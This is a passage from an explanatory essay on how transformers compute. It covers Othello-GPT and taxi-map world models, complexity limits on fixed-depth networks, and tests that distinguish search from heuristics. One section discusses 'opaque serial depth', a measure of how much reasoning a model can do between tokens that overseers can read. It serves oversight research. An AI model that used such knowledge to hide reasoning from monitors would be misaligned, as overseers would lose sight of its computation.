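Next, they trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the model's hidden states. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe made from a small neural network was wrong 1.7% of the time. The same kind of probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained copy of the model, so most of its success came from what the model had learned in training.

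To see whether the model uses this board, they edited the hidden state until the probe's output showed that one square had changed colour. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move it predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. The unedited model made 2.68 errors per position, and the edited model made 0.12. The edited model made only 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce, so memorised games can't explain that result.

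Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they looked for each disc's colour. The model instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A linear probe for this property was 99.6% accurate at the best layer, compared with about 75% for colour. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc in the model's representation of the board by adding one vector to the hidden state at each layer, which left 0.10 errors per position.

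They also found that from about the middle of the game, the model often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than it had the complete internal board, so the board doesn't fully explain its predictions. The researchers suggest that simpler rules may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Yet editing the internal board still changed the model's predictions in these positions, so the model seems to use both the board and the simpler rules.

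The LessWrong post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, gave as its best guess that the model computes the board with many independent rules, each covering a small part of it. An invented example is "if the opponent has just played A4, B4 held the player's disc and C4 holds the opponent's, then B4 is now the opponent's." The post also reported that the evidence for a square's state often rose and fell from layer to layer, which is more likely if many rules each contribute evidence than if a single procedure updates the board once. It could not rule out that the model had also learned a compact algorithm.

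A commenter on the post argued that using local rules might be close to the best that this type of network can do at Othello. A computer program can check the eight directions from a square by running the same few lines of code eight times. A transformer can't loop within a forward pass, so it needs a separate copy of the check for each case. Othello has 960 cases, counting every square where a player can move, every direction and every distance to the disc at the far end of the trapped line. Once the board is known, 960 small rules are enough to determine every legal move in every position. Nobody has shown that Othello-GPT has exactly these rules, but a set of local rules like this can be completely reliable.

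### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan. They wrote each ride as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The training rides were shortest routes, shortest routes with some noise, or random walks. At least 96% of the rides each model generated reached the destination by legal turns.

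They then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn, and the model had to carry on from there. A model with the true map would complete every ride.

| Training data | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest routes | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
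| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that trips in a related test are typically 32 moves long. If each turn has a 1% chance of a detour, about 72% of 32-move trips have no detour. The model trained on shortest routes, whose success rate fell from 99% to 69%, therefore did about as well as a model that fails whenever a detour happens. The model trained on random walks held up far better, though its success rate fell to 51% when the researchers used its lowest-ranked legal turn for 75% of the moves.

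Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by that model's turns, and the map looked little like Manhattan. They concluded that the model was "very far from recovering the true street map".

Beckmann and colleagues examined the hidden states of the random-walk model and found that it had a good map after all. They could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also edited the taxi's position in the hidden state so that a different turn would reach the destination. The model chose the new correct turn in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% when the edit used the position of a random intersection.

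As in factual recall, two separate contributions to the score determine each turn. The representation of the current intersection promotes the legal turns there, and another part of the hidden state, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, promotes turns towards the destination. When they removed the compass, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations. In this account, the model gets the taxi across town without comparing routes.

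The researchers trace the illegal turns to superposition. The model stores overlapping representations of 4,516 intersections in a small part of its hidden state. When the signal for the true position gets weak, a wrong intersection can become the most active one and promote turns that don't exist where the taxi is. This happens mostly when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its goal. Such cases make up 0.1% of the training data and 5.4% of the test. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of test rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours on 75% of moves rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of the position explains only some of those failures.

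The reanalysis supports a usable map only in the model trained on random walks. In the models trained on shortest and noisy shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, respectively. The conclusion that these two models lack a usable map seems right. The difference seems to come mostly from the training data, since shortest routes give a model few examples of what happens off those routes.

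### Orbits and new tasks

A model can use an internal map for the task it was trained on and still be unable to use it for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Kepler's laws predict the paths of planets, while Newton's law of gravitation explains those paths by a force that also applies to many other problems. The researchers trained a transformer to predict orbits, then gave it a small amount of data for a new task, such as predicting the force on a planet. A model that had learned Newton's mechanics should extend those few examples correctly to new cases, but the models trained on orbits consistently failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

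In Othello, the same method showed that models generalizing from a few examples tended to treat two boards as similar if both allowed the same next moves, even when the discs were in different places. This is a reasonable criticism of the claim that Othello-GPT has a full model of the game, because next-move prediction rewards little beyond knowing which moves are legal.

Beckmann and colleagues found the same grouping in their taxi model, but they think it helps. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, so when the model confuses two of them, its next turn is often still legal. In a smaller random-walk model, the groups appeared early in training, before the individual intersections became distinct. So the grouping can coexist with an accurate map, but this doesn't address the result on orbits, which concerns tasks the model wasn't trained for.

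### Whether heuristics are all there is

The way models recall facts and work out legal moves and turns at an intersection fits the claim in *The Heuristics Hypothesis* that a bag of heuristics is "all there is" in a network. But this isn't strong evidence for the claim, since, as the author concedes, an unlimited bag could reproduce any computation. The author argues that the hypothesis still makes a more testable claim, that people will be able to understand a network once it is broken down into heuristics. One commenter objected that this doesn't follow, because a description of a computer as a pile of logic gates is almost impossible to understand even though each gate is easy to understand.

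The author replied that automated tools could help and that researchers probably wouldn't need to understand so many heuristics at once. A commenter suggested adding limits, such as requiring each heuristic to depend on fewer than five heuristics below it and affect fewer than five above it. Researchers could then look for a network that breaks them. The author agreed that this would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to do more experiments first. Without such limits, as the author accepts, the hypothesis also can't rule out a search built from heuristics. This makes it easier to defend but much less useful for predicting what a model will do.

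In particular, it doesn't imply that models fail on new problems. The author says that networks generalise by combining heuristics in new ways, although people often take "heuristics" to mean that a model can handle only cases close to its training data. The experiments in this section mostly support the author. The two rules for divisibility by 6 work for every number, and Othello-GPT predicts legal moves on boards that can't occur in a real game. Both depend on rules that respond to the right properties, such as who owns the discs next to an empty square, and new cases have those properties too.

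The model trained on shortest taxi routes did not reliably represent its position, so after a detour its rules lacked the input they needed. The reversal curse is a different failure, in which the model has a rule for recalling a fact in one direction but not the other. Even a network with the right rules can fail when an unusual situation weakens the signals those rules respond to, as in the taxi model trained on random walks.

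The comments on the post include a dispute about a case between these extremes, the shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "stay" becomes "tubz". A commenter cited a study in which a language model, writing out its reasoning, was unusually good at shifts of 13, the most common kind online. It was also better at small shifts than at large ones. The first result suggests memorisation. The commenter took the second as evidence of a real but error-prone procedure, since each extra step is another chance to go wrong. The author replied that a set of rules such as "a becomes b" and "b becomes c", which the network can chain only a limited number of times, would produce the same errors. The two explanations may describe the same mechanism, but researchers could test the author's by looking inside the network for a separate rule for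 each letter and for other components that chain the rules together.

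## Why some questions need many steps in sequence

A model that solves a shift cipher by chaining rules such as "b becomes c" has to finish the chain before its last layer. Each layer runs once per forward pass, so a 32-layer model has 32 rounds of attention and MLPs, whether it is naming the capital of France or working through a long chain of deductions. It can do a lot of computation in each round, but it can't add rounds for a harder question.

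A model can often perform fewer sequential steps than it has layers. "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" is a multi-hop question, meaning that the model has to find one fact (France) before it can look up the next (Paris). If "France" appears in the hidden state only above the layers that store capitals, the model can't go back to those layers to find Paris. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes a change to the network that lets lower layers reuse information from higher layers at other positions, which substantially improved accuracy on such questions. It also reports that models with too few layers fail some multi-hop tasks because the chain of steps stops partway.

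### Following a table of pointers

Suppose a question describes eight numbered boxes, each holding a slip with the number of another box, and asks which box you reach if you start at box 1 and follow the slips eight times. In this table, the row for one move lists the numbers on the slips, and the other rows follow from it.

| Starting box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
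| After 1 move | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| After 2 moves | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After 4 moves | 3 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After 8 moves | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The obvious method opens one box at a time, in the order 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 4, 6, 8. That takes eight lookups, and each can start only after the previous one has finished.

A faster method squares the whole table. If f(i) is the box you reach from box i in one move, then f(f(i)) is the box you reach in two, and computing it for all eight boxes gives the row for two moves. For example, box 1 leads to box 4 and box 4 leads to box 6, so two moves from box 1 end at box 6. Doing the same to the new row gives the row for four moves, and doing it again gives the row for eight. The number of rounds grows as log₂ k, so three rounds are enough for k = 8 and ten for k = 1,024. If k isn't a power of two, you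 can combine rows. For example, you can make 13 moves as 8, then 4, then 1.

Squaring requires more width, meaning more work done at the same time. It uses 24 lookups where the obvious method uses eight, and it fills in seven columns that the question doesn't need. On a single processor the extra lookups would waste time, but a transformer can handle them because attention looks things up from every position in the text at once.

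Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a version of this task with letters. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last letter is a. The previous a is followed by b, so one hop gives b. The b before that one is followed by c, so two hops give c. They proved that a transformer can do k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers and one attention head per layer. The hidden states don't have to grow with k, because the extra work is spread over the positions in the text. They also trained small transformers on up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for 4 hops, five for 8 and six for 16, matching the formula, and the attention patterns resembled those in the proof. So ordinary training can find this shortcut, at least in a small model trained only on this task.

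A model can also follow the pointers in writing. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes the straightforward way, in which each step uses the pointer found in the previous step to find the next one. This is slower than squaring. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps needs at least k tokens for k hops, unless it is very wide.

Squaring doesn't help with every repeated operation. A hash function such as SHA-256 scrambles any input into 256 bits that look random. Using squaring to find the result of hashing a word 1,000 times would require a table with a row for each of the 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷ rows. The method for the boxes would work on a hash with only eight possible values. For SHA-256, the table is too big to write down and the function has no known structure that could replace it, so the only known way to get the result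 is to compute the hashes in sequence. Nobody has proved that no shortcut exists.

### What theory says about fixed depth

Complexity theorists study parallel computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. One kind, the threshold gate, outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Even multiplying two long numbers is in TC⁰, so the small transformers that failed to learn multiplication did not run into this limit.

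Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that each number inside the model has about log n bits of precision, where n is the number of input tokens. This is enough to store a pointer to any position in the text but not to pack the whole text into one vector. They trace the limit to the transformer's design, which speeds up training by processing all the tokens in parallel.

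For most problems, the further claim that they lie outside TC⁰ rests on a conjecture, and proofs are rare. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) points out that any proof that a problem lies outside TC⁰ would also prove that these transformers cannot solve it. In the table, L is the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little memory, P is the class it can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. NC is the class of problems that parallel computers can solve in a number of rounds that grows only as a power of log n.

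| Claim about log-precision transformers | Status |
|---|---|
| With a fixed number of layers, they can solve only problems in TC⁰ | Proved |
| With a fixed number of layers, they can't solve every planning problem | Proved |
| With a fixed number of layers, they can't always tell whether two points in a graph are connected | Assumes TC⁰ ≠ L |
| With a fixed number of layers, they can't always tell whether a conclusion follows from rules of the form "if A and B, then C" | Assumes TC⁰ ≠ P |
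| With a fixed number of layers, they can't solve every SAT problem | Assumes TC⁰ ≠ NP |
| Even if layers grow as log n, they can't always tell whether a conclusion follows from such rules | Assumes NC ≠ P |

Most researchers expect these conjectures to hold. The proof that TC⁰, in the form that applies here, can't solve the general planning problem doesn't depend on them. In that problem, actions switch facts on and off, and the goal is some combination of facts. It is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and theorists have proved that this form of TC⁰ doesn't include all such problems.

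The claim that k hops need about log k layers also rests on a conjecture. The conjecture is that if many machines each hold a small part of a drawing and exchange messages in rounds, they need about log N rounds to tell one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points. Sanford and colleagues showed that such machines can imitate a transformer, so a much shallower transformer that could answer k-hop questions would refute the conjecture.

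A model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning, because the 2022 theorem doesn't cover models that read their own output. Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023) that a transformer of constant size can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve linear equations if it writes out the steps. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved more generally in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that T written steps are enough for any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve. But Merrill and Sabharwal note in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a fixed-depth transformer that writes only about log n steps still can't get beyond TC⁰.

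### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

All these limits are asymptotic, so they apply only to inputs above some unspecified length. A transformer with a fixed depth may still solve every instance that anyone actually gives it. To find out how long an input it can handle, researchers look at how quickly the required number of layers grows with input length.

One family of problems comes from automata, simple machines with a fixed number of possible states that read one symbol at a time. In a shell game with five cups, for example, the state is the current order of the cups and each symbol is a shuffle. A network can find the order after n shuffles in about log₂ n rounds instead of n steps. Any two shuffles in a row amount to a single shuffle, so the network can combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on until one is left. This is the same method as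 squaring the table of boxes. It works because five cups have only 120 possible shuffles, so a combined shuffle never takes more space to store than a single one.

Liu, Ash and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) that shallow transformers can simulate automata in this way. Merrill and Sabharwal objected in 2025 that the construction needed different weights for each input length and left out standard parts of a transformer. Their own construction uses the same weights for every length. It is a looped transformer, which passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly. A version with separate layers needs 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers for a string of n symbols.

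They also showed that a number of layers growing as log n is enough to solve graph connectivity, the problem of whether any path leads from one of n points to another. The network first marks which pairs of points have a direct link. In each later round, it marks a pair if two paths it has already found connect them through a third point, which doubles the maximum path length it can detect. This takes 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers.

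By these formulas, a transformer with 32 layers can handle any automaton on strings of up to 64 symbols and connectivity on graphs of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, the limits are 262,144 symbols and about two billion points. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 symbols, which leave out the rounding up in its formula.) For graphs, the construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space to check every possible intermediate point for every pair. This is about two million tokens for 128 points and about 10²⁸ for two billion, so the number of tokens becomes the obstacle long before the number of layers does.

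A transformer might be able to represent a method without being able to learn it, so Merrill and Sabharwal also ran an experiment. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, and asked for the combined result after each one. Their measure was the longest sequence on which a model was still at least 95% accurate. With the width fixed, the fitted line was

layers = 4.8 × log₂ n − 15.8

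which works out to sequences of about 23 rearrangements for 6 layers and about 310 for 24 layers. When they kept 6 layers and made the model wider, each doubling of the width added only about 7 rearrangements. Depth is therefore much the cheaper way to buy longer sequences on this task.

General-purpose models may not use their depth this well. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes earlier studies that found that the second half of a language model's layers contributed much less to the hidden state than the first half, and found no evidence that models use later layers to combine intermediate results on multi-hop questions. Those studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer, which could hide a few tokens where depth matters. But *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) trained transformers on deductions from rules of the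 form "if A and B, then C", and took care to remove patterns that allow guessing. As the models got deeper, those that answered immediately approached the performance of those that wrote out their reasoning. Deduction from such rules is one of the problems that a transformer with about log n layers can't solve in general if NC ≠ P. This theorem is compatible with the training results because it allows success at any particular problem size.

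### Steps without search, and search without many steps

A question can need many steps without needing any search. A model that hashed a word 1,000 times would compute for a long time, but it would never generate, compare or choose between candidates.

Search doesn't always need many sequential steps either. The brute-force program for making 24 tries up to 7,680 expressions one after another, but a wide enough network could evaluate them all at once. Each expression takes three operations and a check against 24, and then 13 rounds of pairwise comparison pick out one that works, for a total of fewer than 20 sequential steps. This still meets the working definition of search because it generates candidates, evaluates them and chooses among them. In principle, a model could do it in one forward pass.

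However, the width needed to check every possibility in parallel grows quickly. SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values for a set of variables that satisfy a list of conditions. With 20 variables there are about a million combinations to check. With 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Every known method that solves all SAT problems takes exponentially long on some of them, though nobody has proved that every possible method must. Practical SAT programs do solve many very large problems, mostly because each dead end they reach rules out other combinations. This makes the search sequential, because a program can't rule out those combinations until it reaches the dead end. A network's width limits how many combinations it can check in parallel, and its depth limits how many of these sequential steps it can take.

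Planning can be sequential even when the number of possibilities is small. If every action has a certain outcome, a planner can find good routes by doubling, as with connectivity, because the best way from A to B is the same wherever you go afterwards. This no longer works if actions have random outcomes. The best first half of a plan then depends on how good each possible halfway point is, which depends on the second half, so a planner normally works backwards from the end one step at a time. Theorists call such a problem a Markov decision process, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that solving it is as hard as any problem in P. If NC ≠ P, no fast parallel method exists for it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, take this to suggest that a network with limited depth would struggle to do much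 planning in one forward pass. That is reasonable for planning in general, but a model could still give good plans in familiar situations by using heuristics from training.

A transformer can also split a search between its layers and the steps it writes out. Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, studied transformers that look for a path through a graph by writing out a depth-first search, one move per token, including the moves back from dead ends. They proved that two layers can do this efficiently, while a single layer would need a size that grows with the square of the number of points. Extra layers let the model check before each move whether the target is within a certain distance. With k layers, for k of at least 3, that distance is 1 + 2^(k−3) moves, which is 2 for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. These results show that suitable weights exist.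 Ma and Sojoudi's proof that training finds them covers only two layers and carefully chosen training data.

### Opaque serial depth

People who oversee AI systems can read a model's chain of thought but not its hidden states, so they would like to know how much sequential work a model can do between one written token and the next. Counting layers is a crude measure, because designs differ in what a layer contains. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measure it with circuits. Each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, taking the larger of two, or applying a function to a single number. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, and the depth of a network is

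depth = the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function

where the circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that cap, a giant lookup table would make every function look shallow.

Adding n numbers in pairs takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, so adding four takes 2. A network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output takes 9 steps. The first layer takes 2, one to multiply and one to apply its function to each result. The second takes 4 because it multiplies, adds four numbers and applies its function. The output takes 3 because it multiplies and adds four numbers.

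Brown-Cohen and colleagues define *opaque* serial depth by marking some points in the computation as interpretable, meaning that people can read what is there. For an ordinary language model, these points are the tokens. The opaque serial depth is the largest depth between one set of interpretable points and the next. A model that writes 10,000 tokens does far more sequential work than one that writes a single token, but its opaque serial depth is still about that of one forward pass.

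Finding the shallowest possible circuit is too hard, so researchers calculated upper bounds on its depth for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, at the longest text each model accepts. They did this both by hand and with a program that works on any network.

| Model | By hand | By program |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,754 | 11,268 |
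| Gemma 3 27B | 11,662 | 14,856 |

These numbers count elementary arithmetic operations, not steps of reasoning. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, so each contributes about 170, mostly for adding up long lists of numbers. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 to the depth of the smallest model. The program also gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such designs probably have lower depth. They tested only one such model, with a sequence length of 512 tokens, and other differences between the models could explain much of the gap.

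The measure depends heavily on what counts as interpretable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave to the user. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later proposed a stricter rule. A written token counts as a break in the opaque computation only if it comes from a model that first learned to produce human-readable material. Developers must not have added new kinds of output since, or changed the model to read its tokens as another kind of data, such as encoded hidden states. They also can't adjust the weights by passing training signals back through the tokens, as they could with ordinary hidden states. Redwood calls the depth between such points NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

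Under this rule, a model's tokens still count as readable even if its chain of thought becomes garbled during normal training. Redwood accepts this weakness in exchange for being able to work out a model's NLS depth before training, from the design and the training plan alone. A direct test of how much a model can do without writing would be closer to what overseers care about, but it requires a trained model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try to bring out its abilities.

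Redwood puts Gemma 3 1B at 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure. The stricter rule isn't the reason, since both count the model's ordinary tokens as readable. Redwood allows a gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so one gate can do several operations at once. For a standard transformer, the depth is roughly

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

where width is the size of the hidden state and length is the number of tokens. For Gemma 3 1B this gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976, close to the detailed count.

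DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, has an unusually high depth because each layer runs two long sequences of normalisation steps, which rescale just 16 numbers and use no learned weights. These steps add 12,200 to its depth but are harmless because they give it no room to reason, and Redwood calls counting them a flaw in the definition. Still, no open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. Depth has grown slowly, roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, and Redwood estimates that it will double every three to four years if the trend continues. Outsiders have to rely on public statements about closed models. For example, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the computation in its frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's in depth. A looped transformer could increase depth much faster,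 because running the whole network k times before each token multiplies the depth by k.

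## How to tell search from lookup

Reading a model's answers can never completely rule out a lookup table. A model accepts a limited amount of text, so it has a finite number of possible inputs, and a large enough table could list its reply to each one.

Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* imagines a conversation machine that is a table of this kind. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour with one party always replying sensibly, and they write that party's lines as Block's Aunt Bertha might have said them. When a tester types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second line. It narrows the list again after the tester's next remark. Block concluded that the machine would talk as sensibly as a person but have "the intelligence of a toaster". A reply to Block, *Behaviorism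 and psychologism*, argues that the machine's conversation, rather than its inner workings, would show that it lacks intelligence.

Block also imagined a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once, with white against one and black against the other. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so his moves look like the product of deep calculation even though he does none.

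### What counting rules out

Block anticipated the objection that his table would be far too large. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense, which Block called an arbitrary guess, and an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations. Block replied that his argument only needed the machine to be logically possible. This is a fair reply in a debate about the concept of intelligence, but a real model could not store a table that large.

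The computer scientist Hector Levesque made the same objection using addition in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He imagined a person who can't add, in a room with a book that lists the sum of any twenty ten-digit numbers. The book would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A book with only 10²⁰ entries would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random question.

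The same arithmetic applies to questions that people actually ask language models. A table for adding two three-digit numbers needs 10⁶ entries of 11 bits each, or about 1.4 megabytes, which any modern model could hold. A table for adding ten three-digit numbers needs 10³⁰ entries, or about 3 × 10²³ if it ignores the order of the numbers. A model that used a trillion 16-bit weights only for this table could store the answers to about one question in 250 billion. On the rest, it could guess 4,995, the most common sum, and be right about once in 2,300 tries. So a model that gets even 1% of such questions right must be computing something.

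This argument works only if the questions are a random sample from the whole range. People often ask the same questions, and a modest lookup table could cover many of those.

Counting doesn't rule out a small set of rules that combine to answer many questions. Levesque described a second, pamphlet-sized book with a 10 × 10 table of digit sums and four short procedures for adding columns and carrying. It handles all 10²⁰⁰ questions. Block described a conversational machine with a fairly small number of stored exchanges plus "a bag of tricks". His example was Joseph Weizenbaum's program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Neither the pamphlet nor the psychiatrist program generates candidates and chooses among them. Counting can therefore show that a model doesn't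 store its answers, but not whether it uses heuristics or search.

### Behavioural tests

Behavioural tests change the conditions and check whether performance survives, just as Jones's brilliant play would not survive one of the grandmasters going home. Mechanistic tests look at or edit the model's hidden states. The table lists four of each.

| Test | If the model searches | If it uses a bag of heuristics |
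|---|---|---|
| Make problems deeper, or add options at each step | Accuracy holds until there are too many possibilities to check, then drops | Accuracy declines gradually as cases become less familiar |
| Allow more computation | It solves deeper problems | It gains little |
| Try unfamiliar cases under the same rules | Accuracy stays similar | Accuracy drops if the usual cues are missing |
| Change only the goal | Accuracy stays similar | It keeps giving answers that suit the old goal |
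| Look for alternatives in the hidden states | They include options that it goes on to reject | They may include only the final answer |
| Check how it scores the alternatives | Scores depend on whether an option works | Scores depend on surface cues |
| Edit a planned future step | The present choice changes to fit | The present choice stays the same |
| Switch goals and compare the active components | The same components do the work | Each goal has its own components |

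With b options at each step and d steps, there are bᵈ possible sequences. A model that can check a million sequences can search 6 steps ahead with 10 options per step, but only 3 steps ahead with 100. If a model is searching, the depth at which its accuracy drops should therefore shift by a predictable amount when the number of options changes. A model that instead applies a chain of rules, each right 98% of the time, should show a smooth decline in accuracy, to 82% after 10 steps and 36% after 50.

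A sudden collapse in accuracy on harder problems, like the one the Apple team reported, is therefore not evidence against search, because a search also fails suddenly when it reaches its limit. Real curves are also messier than these. If good heuristics cut 100 options at each step to 3 worth checking, a search of a million sequences can reach 12 steps instead of 3. Deeper problems also tend to be rarer in training data, so heuristics get worse with depth.

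Extra computation should help a search at a predictable rate. With 10 options per step, each tenfold increase in computation lets the search go one step deeper. But a model may also gain from extra computation because the problem needs many steps in sequence, like repeated hashing, with no choices to make. Testers can control for this with problems that are equally long but have only one option at each step. They also need to know which part of the system is searching. A model that is right 30% of the time on independent tries will have at least one right answer in ten tries 97% of the time. If a separate program picks out that answer, the program and the model are searching together, even if the model alone only guesses.

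Unfamiliar cases are hard to produce because developers don't fully know what is in the training data. Millière and Buckner list two ways in which a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons. The training data may have contained the test questions or similar ones, which researchers call contamination, or the right answers may correlate with a shallow pattern. Random questions from a very large range, such as ones with ten three-digit numbers, make it nearly certain that the answers weren't in the training data, but the method may have been. Researchers can get around this by training small models on text they control. Millière and Buckner describe models trained only on sentences in which the subject and verb were next to each other. These models still made the two agree in new sentences with many words in between, where a rule that matches the verb to the nearest noun would have failed.

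Failure on unfamiliar cases can also mislead, because the test itself may be partly at fault. In one set of tests with artificially generated sentences, transformers failed almost completely when the nesting was deeper than in their training examples. Later work traced part of the failure to quirks in how the test wrote out meanings, and the models did much better after researchers removed them. Success on unfamiliar cases isn't proof of search either, since Othello-GPT's local rules worked on boards that no legal game could produce.

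Changing the goal is the most useful behavioural test because everything else in the question stays the same. In the puzzle with 4, 7, 8 and 8, a tester can change the target from 24 to 25. With that one number changed, the brute-force program will find 8 × (4 − 7/8), but the rule "24 is 4 × 6, so make 6" no longer helps. If a model does well on 24 and badly on 25 over many hands that can make both, it probably has rules specific to 24.

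A model that does well on both isn't necessarily searching, because its rules may take the goal as an input. The taxi model with the goal compass, for example, can head for any destination without any sign that it compares routes. The test is harder to pass with such rules when the goal is rare or strange in the training data.

### Tests inside the network

The hand 4, 7, 8, 8 has at least two solutions, (7 − 8/8) × 4, which makes 6 first, and (4 + 7 − 8) × 8, which makes 3 first. Suppose a probe finds both 6 and 3 in a model's hidden states before it writes anything, and the model goes on to use 6. The model has represented an alternative that it rejected. If researchers suppress the 6, a model that keeps alternatives should switch to the solution that uses 3, while a model with only one route should fail. Some searches try one candidate at a time, though, so researchers may have to look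 for the rejected options at different layers or text positions.

This result could still come from heuristics. One rule might raise the score for 6 when the hand contains a 4, while another raises the score for 3 when it contains an 8. Suppressing one rule would leave the other in place, without the model ever checking whether either target is possible. Researchers can test for this by comparing the score for 3 on this hand with its score on 3, 3, 8, 8, where the numbers left after using an 8 (3, 3 and 8) can't make 3. A rule that responds to an 8 gives the same score both times. If the model evaluates the option, the score should be lower on the second hand.

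Researchers can test for look-ahead by editing a model's representation of a future step. Suppose a model asked to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8 would normally write (7 − 8/8) × 4. If replacing "× 4" with "× 8" in its hidden states before it starts writing makes it begin with "(4 + 7" instead of "(7", the planned ending affected the opening. Researchers have run versions of this test on networks that play chess and Sokoban. A positive result shows that planned later steps affect earlier ones, but not that the model compared several endings.

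The last test in the table checks whether one mechanism serves many goals. If a network has a general search procedure, disabling it should hurt performance on many kinds of problem, and copying a goal from one run into another should make the procedure work towards the new goal. Shared components are only weak evidence of a general procedure, since nearly every task uses the parts that read numbers or copy words. Separate components are also weak evidence against search, because a transformer that can't loop might need several copies of a search at different depths.

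### Published criteria for planning

Researchers have turned some of these ideas into procedures. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, set out to distinguish planning, in which a model picks a later word in advance and writes towards it, from improvising one word at a time. They describe hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that splits each state into a small number of active features. A feature counts as planning if it meets two criteria:

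- **Future-token encoding:** a token that the model will write later is among those the feature promotes most strongly.
- **Precursor influence:** subtracting the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token between there and the later token, and removes the later token from the output.

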